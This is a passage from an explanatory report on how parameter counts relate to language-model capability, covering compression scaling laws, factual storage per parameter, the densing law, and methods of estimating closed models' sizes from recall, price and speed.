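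This effective size replaces N in the Chinchilla law. It is the size of a high-precision model that would reach the same loss with the same amount of training text. The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding, and was about 2.7 for weights. Leaving out a small offset in the fit, the rule multiplies the parameter count by 0.95 at 8 bits, 0.78 at 4 bits and 0.67 at 3 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit weights would perform like a high-precision model with about 54 billion parameters.

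Rounding only the weights saves memory but doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. Reducing compute also requires rounding the intermediate results, called activations, and each kind of rounding multiplies the effective parameter count by another factor below one. Kumar and colleagues assumed that training compute rises in proportion to the number of bits, and found that 7 or 8 bits gave the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

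They found a separate rule for models that developers train at 16 bits and quantize afterwards:

extra loss ∝ (training tokens^0.51 / parameters^0.34) × e^(−bits / 0.59)

Each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Doubling the training text raises it by 42%, so small models with very long training runs are damaged most. Under this rule, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would lose about seven times as much as Chinchilla from the same rounding, although this estimate extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the rule. For a small enough model at low enough precision, extra training eventually makes the quantized version worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding errors do more damage. Consistent with this, Urdshals and colleagues found that the Pythia models generally needed more distinct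 parameter values as training went on.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute the role of data. They examined models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, at many points during training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit quantization stayed nearly level for most of an 11-trillion-token run, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end. In a controlled test on models with 160 million parameters, quantization did similar damage after training runs of quite different lengths, once the learning rate had come down.

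Kumar and colleagues had tried one other learning-rate schedule, on their smallest model, and still found that damage grew with data. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also reports that error grows with the number of training tokens, for models trained with 4-bit weights and activations. In that study, an eightfold change in learning rate made almost no difference. So more data may well do some harm, but tokens per parameter alone isn't enough to predict how much quantization will damage a particular model.

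### Putting zeros and bits on one scale

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, used the same idea of an effective parameter count to compare pruning with quantization. They trained models in compressed form from the start and gave each kind of compression a multiplier. A multiplier of 0.9 means that 100 compressed parameters give the same loss as 90 ordinary 16-bit ones.

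| Compression during training | Multiplier | Effective size of a 70-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit weights | 0.923 | 65 billion |
| 2-bit weights | 0.702 | 49 billion |
| 1-bit weights | 0.466 | 33 billion |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 0.857 | 60 billion |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 0.747 | 52 billion |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 0.067 | 5 billion |
| Half the weights zero | 0.871 | 61 billion |
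| Three quarters of the weights zero | 0.622 | 44 billion |

Setting half of a model's weights to zero reduces quality about as much as using 8 bits for weights and activations, and in principle it saves the same amount of computation. With further compression, quantization does better. Using 4 bits for weights and activations cuts computation about as much as setting three quarters of the weights to zero, but the model keeps a higher effective size.

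The multipliers also help a developer decide how to fill a fixed amount of memory. All the models in this table would take up 35 gigabytes, ignoring the scales:

| Bits per weight | Nominal parameters | Effective parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 17.5 billion | 17.5 billion |
| 4 | 70 billion | 65 billion |
| 2 | 140 billion | 98 billion |
| 1 | 280 billion | 130 billion |

Over this range, the nominal parameter count grows 16-fold, the effective count grows about sevenfold, and the memory stays the same. The larger models would still need more arithmetic per token, because rounding only the weights doesn't reduce the number of multiplications.

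Frantar and colleagues are much more optimistic about low precision than Kumar and colleagues. Their multiplier implies that a model with 4-bit weights and activations has to be only about a third larger to make up the loss, although they left the attention calculation at full precision. *QuEST* (2025) describes a training method that stays stable even with 1-bit weights and activations, and finds the best trade-off near 4 bits instead of 7 or 8. Better training methods evidently reduce the penalty, so a multiplier depends on the method as well as the number of bits.

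In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), Panferov, Volkova and colleagues tested these formulas on models with 30 million to 200 million parameters. Kumar and colleagues' curve fitted poorly at higher precisions, and its overall error was about twice that of the alternatives. Panferov and colleagues also found that they could predict the multiplier for a new format by storing random numbers drawn from a bell curve in that format and measuring how far the stored values are from the originals. The smaller this error, the closer the multiplier is to 1.

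They also found that multipliers can be combined. The multiplier for a model with 4-bit weights, half of them zero, is roughly the product of the two separate ones. With Frantar and colleagues' figures, that is 0.923 × 0.871, or 0.80, so a 70-billion-parameter model would perform like one with 56 billion. It would take up about 26 gigabytes, including the markers that show which weights are zero. Researchers still use this approach for very low precision, as in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026). But all these multipliers measure loss, so they don't show which abilities suffer.

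### Does removable mean unnecessary?

Experiments in which a model keeps its scores after losing half its weights show only that the model can do without some half of them on a given set of tests. They don't establish that half the weights were unnecessary in general.

That half changes with the task. Zhou and colleagues selected the most important 6% of expert neurons for each of several domains, such as medicine, code and mathematics. The selections from two samples of text in the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, depending on the model, but those from two different domains overlapped by only 15% to 24%. A neuron that seems useless for code may therefore be important for medicine. Parts can also substitute for one another, so if two experts do nearly the same job, either can be removed without much harm, but removing both could do serious harm.

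A pruned model can also be worse than a smaller unpruned one, because its remaining parameters were trained to work with the ones that were removed. Song and Zheng removed a quarter of the feed-forward width from Qwen3.5-9B, which gave it the same width as Qwen3.5-4B. The pruned model still had well over 6 billion parameters, since at most a quarter were removed, but it did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model on all four tests, both in single attempts and in coverage. They also removed three quarters of the experts from a 122-billion-parameter model and compared it with an unpruned 35-billion-parameter model. The pruned model matched the smaller one on the AIME and slightly beat it on the other maths test, but it lost on both coding tests.

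Even parameters that a finished model can spare may have helped it learn. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin described "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that exist before training and can learn well on their own. But to find them, the researchers first had to train the whole network and see which weights mattered. Frantar and colleagues' sparse models also depended on the full set of weights. The training procedure reselected which half to set to zero before each prediction, so a weight that was zero at one step could return later. For every 70 weights in the design, the finished model had 35 non-zero weights but performed like an ordinary model with 61. An ordinary model trained with 35 from the start would perform worse. Similarly, in Li, Rothermel and colleagues' experiments, adding experts lowered the loss even though each token used only a few of them.

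The nominal parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how small a usable copy of a model can be. This matters both for judging what hardware can run the copy and for deciding whether it legally counts as the same model. Forecasters can't correct the count with a standard discount either, because the loss from compression depends on the task. Removing half of Kimi K2's experts barely changed its coding scores but lowered its multiple-choice scores by 14 points.

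## Stored knowledge and reasoning skill at a given size

Kimi K2's losses may be uneven because a model can do without some of its parameters when it applies a general method, but not when it has to recall a particular fact. If so, parameter count still measures how many facts a model can hold.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training transformers on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name and six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. A program chose almost all of these at random, so one can calculate how much information they contain. A choice among 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and a choice among 67,200 birth dates takes 16 bits. The city where a person works adds no information, because it follows from the employer. A whole biography contains about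 48 bits, plus a few for the name. The largest data set described 20 million people, so it contained about a billion bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li then used each model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter after being trained on each fact 1,000 times. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

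At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of facts, or 1.75 gigabytes, an eighth of the space its parameters occupy at 16 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li believe 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate total 20.5 billion words, but their conversion from words to bits is a guess.

Models often store less than this. With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell another 20-fold, but putting a special marker before every useful passage reduced that loss to twofold. Rounding a trained model's parameters to 8 bits did not reduce its capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An MoE model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less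 than a dense model of the same total size, although it used 8.8% of its parameters on each token.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no meaning at all. Their sequences had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and every sequence 704. There was no pattern to learn, and a model could predict the tokens better than chance only by remembering them:

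memorised bits = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the model's help

A model that gives the right 11-bit token a probability of one half needs only 1 bit to encode it, so it has memorised the other 10. As the data sets grew, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences. Training at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision didn't add to storage capacity.

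The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to random labels and finds 0.78. In all three studies, however, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. The figure for 7 billion parameters assumes that this continues well beyond the sizes tested. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that figure would be 3.15 gigabytes.

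An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens could store only about 0.002 bits per token, a tiny fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

If parameter count limits how many facts a model can store, a test of obscure facts should give some indication of the model's size. Bojie Li built such a test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026) and revised it after criticism. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest ask for facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a bridge opened, or a little-known computer scientist's research field and one piece of evidence for it, like a paper.

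Six "landmark" models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly but one with 32 billion doesn't. The top tier contains questions that all six models get wrong. A model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers.

After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Bojie Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models from 19 developers. The slope is the published one, and the constant follows from the published estimates:

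score ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.24

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points. Bojie Li's explanation for this logarithmic growth is that a few facts appear constantly in text and most are rare, so a larger model learns rarer facts, but each further gain takes many more parameters.

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91), partly because the models range so widely in size, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. A more practical test is to leave out one model at a time and predict its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval extends about threefold in either direction. A few predictions were much worse. The method predicted 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

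For the 41 MoE models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. This fits the biography experiment, in which idle experts still stored facts. But Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, a narrow range that makes a low R² more likely. The gap was much smaller in the first version of the study, where the median error was 1.49-fold using total parameters and 1.69-fold using active ones.

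Reading the line backwards gives estimates for closed models, whose developers don't publish their sizes. These are some of the estimates from the revised version:

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
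| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

Because the scale is logarithmic, five more points are enough to double the size estimate. Refusals can lower a score by far more than that, since a model that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, while the share of refusals on fifth-tier questions rose from 15% to 85%. Sonnet 4 would be more than 20 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet if the line were taken literally. Bojie Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds, and attributes the low figure for Opus 4.8 to refusals too.

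The scoring rules matter just as much. The first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and flattened the fitted line. Sturb and LawrenceC removed the adjustment and 131 doubtful questions and got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion, which they don't consider reliable either. Bojie Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models", and then dropped the deduction in the revision, which gives 4.7 trillion. There are also very few open models above a trillion parameters to calibrate against. The test can probably distinguish a model of 50 billion parameters from one of several trillion, provided that neither refuses to answer.

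### The densing law

Sizes and scores on many other tests have drifted apart. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe the change using a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size of a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, that would get the same benchmark scores. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count. Gemma-2-9B has a density of about 3, so it does as well as a reference model with roughly 27 billion parameters. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1.

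Xiao and colleagues found the effective size by training small reference models and fitting a scaling law for their loss on the benchmark answers. They then used larger existing models to relate that loss to benchmark scores. The largest reference model had 828 million parameters, so effective sizes in the billions are extrapolations.

In a sample of 29 open models, the highest density achieved so far doubled about every 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model can match one about 11 times its size from a year earlier. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because after ten years a model with about three parameters would match one from the start of the period with 70 billion.

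Part of the rise in density comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better data, and note that Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model would have a density of about 2.9 without any improvement in design or data quality, but it would have used five times as much training compute as the larger one.

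The rate also depends on the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues used five, covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. They acknowledge that other tests or reference models would give a different rate, and warn that some developers include material resembling the tests in pretraining data, which raises scores and therefore density.

### Distillation and small models that reason well

Distillation is another way to make a small model stronger. A developer trains the small model, called the "student", to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary text supplies only one correct token at each position. If the next word is "sofa", training raises the probability of "sofa" and lowers the probability of every other word. A teacher might give "sofa" 50%, "couch" 30% and "chair" 10%, and the student can learn much more about the language from these probabilities. The teacher can instead write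 whole texts for the student to train on, such as worked solutions to maths problems. Copying good solutions is often easier than discovering them through reinforcement learning, where the student may get no feedback until it reaches a final answer.

Xiao and colleagues found that distilled models can be less dense, by their measure, than the larger models they came from. Gemma-2-9B was denser than its 27-billion-parameter teacher, but Gemma-2-2B was less dense. Three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, made by pruning and distilling Llama-3.1-8B, were also less dense than the original. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the small models needed more training. These results don't show that distillation failed, because that would require comparing each distilled model with one of the same size trained without a teacher.

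A model trained on another model's output can also pick up its mistakes. When two unrelated models both get an obscure question wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and two other models 36% to 50% of the time. Bojie Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained ERNIE on text from several other models, although the samples are small and nobody outside Baidu can check.

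On a narrow task, a very small model can reason well without a teacher model. *CHASE* (2026) tests models on Mano, a set of artificial problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. At the hardest level, a four-layer model got 37% of the answers right, while a looped version that ran through those layers six times got 99%. The looped version also beat larger looped models, with 6 and 12 layers, that used the same total computation. These results don't show how well the model would do on other tasks.

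### Do skills compress while facts do not?

Bojie Li proposes that the densing law and the storage limit are both right, because the first concerns skills and the second concerns facts. Better training can fit a skill such as arithmetic into fewer parameters, but a founding year takes about 9 bits to pick out from the plausible range, however good the training is.

Looped models allow a clean test of this because they can make extra passes without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares models that make one pass with models that make four, using biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped ones did better on the Mano reasoning task. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, where looping improved reasoning benchmarks more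 than memorisation.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, varying how each budget was split between parameters and training text. For a given budget, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for coding. This difference remained when they matched the share of training text relevant to each skill, though they checked this only at the smallest budget. The best model size for coding also rose with the share of code in the training text.

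The proposal also predicts that newer models should reason better than older ones of the same size but know no more. Bojie Li estimated how fast scores rose each month among open models after allowing for parameter count:

| Test | Models | Gain per month, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
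| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 10 | 0.03 |

In a slightly larger sample of 100 models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, the monthly gain on the obscure facts was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The densing law would imply 1.29. Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result in several ways on the first version's data, and it held up every time. They add that Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover pure recall. The interval is consistent with some progress. At 0.33 points a month, models of a given size would come to know as much as ones 1.8 times larger each year, which is still far below the elevenfold implied by the densing law.

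Extra reasoning before answering probably helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored, but doesn't seem to add new ones. Across 30 pairs of models with and without a thinking mode, thinking raised the score on obscure facts by 2.3 points on average. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the hardest.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest counterexample in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They had a model devise ways to study each Wikipedia article, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself or linking it to other facts, and then use them to generate training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of this text answered factual questions better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

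This result is consistent with the storage limit. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model has room for 2 gigabytes of facts, which is more than Wikipedia contains by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. The result shows how little of that room ordinary training can fill with any particular set of facts. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7% of a set of obscure questions based on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on the relevant articles raised this to 16%, and fine-tuning on the generated study material raised it to 66%.

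The claim that facts don't compress holds for the most a model of a given size can store, but most models may store far less. The steady link between size and recall in Bojie Li's data depends on developers training their models on broadly similar text. A developer who deliberately taught a small model obscure facts could make it look many times larger. Skills have no comparable known limit. Nobody has measured the fewest parameters that general reasoning requires, or what share of an ordinary model's parameters hold facts.

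### When a model can look facts up

A model that can search doesn't need to remember everything. When Lin and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia articles in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 66% of the obscure questions instead of 7%, about as many as after studying the same articles. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, putting the documents in the prompt worked better than studying them, with 44% correct against 27%. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to questions that require reasoning as well as recall.

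The benefit also depends on how well the model uses the text it is given. A 70-billion-parameter Llama given the same articles answered 91% of the Wikipedia questions. It had also received extra training in following instructions, so size may not explain the whole difference. These models received the right document, whereas a search tool has to find it. That is harder if the model has too little stored knowledge of the subject to produce good search terms.

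Looking facts up instead of storing them in a model's parameters saves memory but takes more computation. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 160 trillion FLOP to process a 10,000-token document. A dense 405-billion-parameter model with the fact stored in its parameters would use about 40 trillion FLOP to process a question and answer totaling 50 tokens. In this example, the small model needs about a fiftieth of the memory for its parameters but does four times as much arithmetic.

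## Forecasting capability from model size

Some forecasters extrapolated the historical growth in parameter count, and others worked out how many parameters a model would need to match a human brain. Both approaches became harder to check when the leading developers stopped publishing parameter counts, and later methods mostly don't use them.

### Extrapolating the growth in size

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI analysed the sizes of 237 notable machine-learning systems. Between 1952 and 2018, model size grew from about ten parameters to 30 million, doubling roughly every 40 months. Growth then sped up, especially for language models. From 2018 to 2022, model size doubled every four months, and the largest models reached about 2 trillion parameters.

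But a single trend doesn't describe those four years well. GPT-3 was about ten times as large as earlier systems, and after it came out, many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters or more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between. Model sizes doubled every eight months below this gap but hardly grew above it, where the fitted trend was slightly negative. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models were poor value because developers had to split models across chips in new ways beyond 20 billion parameters. They also suggest that developers wanted the cheapest model that could beat its rivals, so those competing with GPT-3 built above the gap and everyone else built below it.

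These descriptions of the same data lead to very different forecasts for 2026. Doubling every four months for four years multiplies size by 4,096, which would take the largest models from 2 trillion parameters to about 8,000 trillion. Doubling every eight months would take the largest models in the lower group from 20 billion to 1.3 trillion. If the upper group had stayed flat, the largest models would still have about 2 trillion. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the earlier table, has 2.8 trillion. The fast trend's forecast was too high by a factor of hundreds, even compared with the largest sizes reported for closed models.

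### Deriving a size from the brain

A forecaster can't tell from a trend in size what size is enough. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to answer that question for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The main calculation started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with plausible values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra guessed that an AI model would need about ten times as much computation as the brain, because human designs are less efficient. Applying the typical ratio of computation to parameters in existing neural networks then gave a model with a few hundred trillion parameters.

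The amount of training data followed from this size. Cotra assumed that the number of training examples a model needs grows as its parameter count to the power 0.8. The length of an example depends on the task. A model that predicts the next word learns at once whether it was right, but one that runs a long project may have to wait for months. Training compute is then

compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

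Computation per second also grows with size, so total training compute grows as size to the power 1.8. A tenfold error in size therefore produces a 63-fold error in compute. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the brain becomes a 16-million-fold range in training compute, not counting the uncertainty about how long each example lasts.

Cotra combined several versions of this calculation with others that did not use model size, such as an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. These estimates, combined with forecasts of spending and chip prices, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

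The Chinchilla law, published after the report, further raised the estimated compute needed to train the brain-sized model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 300 trillion parameters would need 6,000 trillion tokens and about 10³¹ FLOP. But the law only gives the way to reach a certain loss with the least compute, not the loss at which a model becomes transformative. The brain calculation is weak because it assumes that a model needs a brain-like amount of computation to do a person's work, and nobody has shown how much less a well-trained model could use.

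### The end of disclosure and the return to smaller models

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for parameters to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. Other leading developers also keep their counts secret. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) suggests a commercial motive, because anyone who knew a model's size could estimate what it costs to run.

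Parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but that trend had ended by December 2024. That month, Erdil argued in Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the best models had shrunk by about a factor of ten. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Had growth continued at the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024.

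Open-weight models, whose parameter counts are known, showed the same change. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outperformed the original GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks.

Erdil attributes the change partly to the switch to the Chinchilla law and partly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which encouraged overtraining and distillation. Two newer practices also favoured small models. A model that writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token the user sees has to be fast. Developers had also begun to use compute to generate better training text, which raises the total compute behind a model without making it larger.

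Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, since the switch to the Chinchilla law could happen only once and very small models have limits. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Most developers have not published the parameter counts needed to check this forecast.

### Estimating size from price and speed

Because a busy service has to read nearly all of a model's parameters from memory at each step, memory bandwidth sets a rough speed limit:

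steps per second ≤ combined memory bandwidth / memory taken up by the parameters

Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips can together read about 77 terabytes per second. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.8 terabytes, so if each step reads every parameter, these chips could run at most 43 steps per second. A model one eighth as large could run at most 341. Actual speeds are lower because the chips also have to communicate and read each conversation's stored attention data.

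A model that is both fast and cheap is probably small. A company can run a large model faster by using more chips for fewer users, but that makes each token more expensive. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply models of different sizes could run on H200 chips at $3 an hour each, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

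Erdil warns that the estimate of 200 billion parameters could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. It also depends on the estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and on a guess about OpenAI's markup. The assumed markup matters even more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. With a very efficient set-up, that price might just have covered the cost of running the original GPT-4. Erdil got 400 billion for Sonnet by assuming that Anthropic made a large profit on each token.

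Price without speed is a much weaker guide. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (2026), Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti fitted curves to models with known sizes and prices, then used them to estimate the sizes of closed models. Price explained 46% of the variation in size. These are some of their results:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
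| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 4 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 144,560 trillion | 20,302 to 1,029,328 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues estimate model size from price. They put GPT-5.4 at less than a sixth the size of GPT-5.2, even though it costs more, because they fitted a separate curve for each year. Estimated size rises roughly with the cube of the price on the 2025 curve and with the square on the 2026 curve. They say their estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro is likely inaccurate because no other model in their data was nearly as expensive.

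Such steep curves also turn ordinary price changes into large changes in estimated size. Willison (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The 2026 curve would give 183 trillion parameters at $10 and 117 trillion at $8, so a 20% price cut would lower the estimate by 36% even if the developer changed nothing else.

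### How chip memory limits size

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would fill almost 16 of these servers. A company can split a model this way, but the connections between servers are much slower than those within one, so generating text takes longer.

Newer systems closely connect more chips. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 chips, with about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total. The same 10-trillion-parameter model would fill half of that memory, leaving the rest for users' conversations. The chips could read all the parameters in about 17 milliseconds, which allows at most 58 steps per second. The size of the largest practical model therefore depends partly on the developer's machines, which a curve fitted to past model sizes doesn't account for.

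Memory makes large models expensive to run, but not impossible. Erdil estimated that even a model with 100 trillion parameters could run on 2024 hardware, producing 10 to 20 tokens per second at about $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price, it would have to compete with hiring a person. Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spends longer on each problem.

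### How large the models of 2026 are

The most direct figures for a leading closed model come from Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 Musk said that models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters were in training, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. Neither had been released as Grok 5 by early December.

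For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra there is only a rumour of about 10 trillion, which 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated before the model's release. Anthropic hasn't published the size of any Claude model, and outside estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 differ enormously:

| Evidence | Estimated parameters | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of famous texts | 0.87 trillion | at least 0.43 trillion |
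| Recall of obscure facts | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Price of input tokens | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |

The first row comes from Nikolić, the second from Bojie Li's revised test and the third from Premoli and colleagues. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* notes that Li's test gave 5.3 trillion before the revision. The two recall tests give compatible estimates, but the price estimate is about 30 times the middle estimate, and its whole range lies above theirs.

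Musk's statement allows a rough check on the recall method. It implies that Grok 4 has about 3 trillion parameters, which is within the interval around Bojie Li's estimate. One match within such a wide interval is weak support, but the price curves lack even one match. The most reasonable guess is that the largest models of 2026 have between one and ten trillion parameters in total, which would mean that sizes have grown again since 2024, as Erdil expected. This range is a poor guide to the number of active parameters, which is even less certain for closed models.

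### What predicts benchmark scores

Even an exact parameter count would predict scores well only among models of the same family and generation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale using their results on many benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are the scores for three generations of Meta's Llama models:

| Family | 7 or 8 billion | 13 billion | 33 or 34 billion | 65 or 70 billion | 405 billion |
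| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA (February 2023) | 91.4 | 96.5 | 105.6 | 109.0 | |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 94.5 | 103.4 | 102.9 | 113.6 | |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 115.5 | | | 125.1 | 127.7 |

Within each family, larger models almost always score higher. But the smallest model's score rose 24 points in 17 months, more than the 18-point gap between the smallest and largest models in the first family. Parameter count is also unreliable for comparing models from different companies. Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion parameters and scores 114.6, while Microsoft's phi-3-mini, from 2024, has 3.8 billion and scores 117.3. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the two models may be equally good, although PaLM is 142 times the size of phi-3-mini. Scientific American also reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion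 in 2024.

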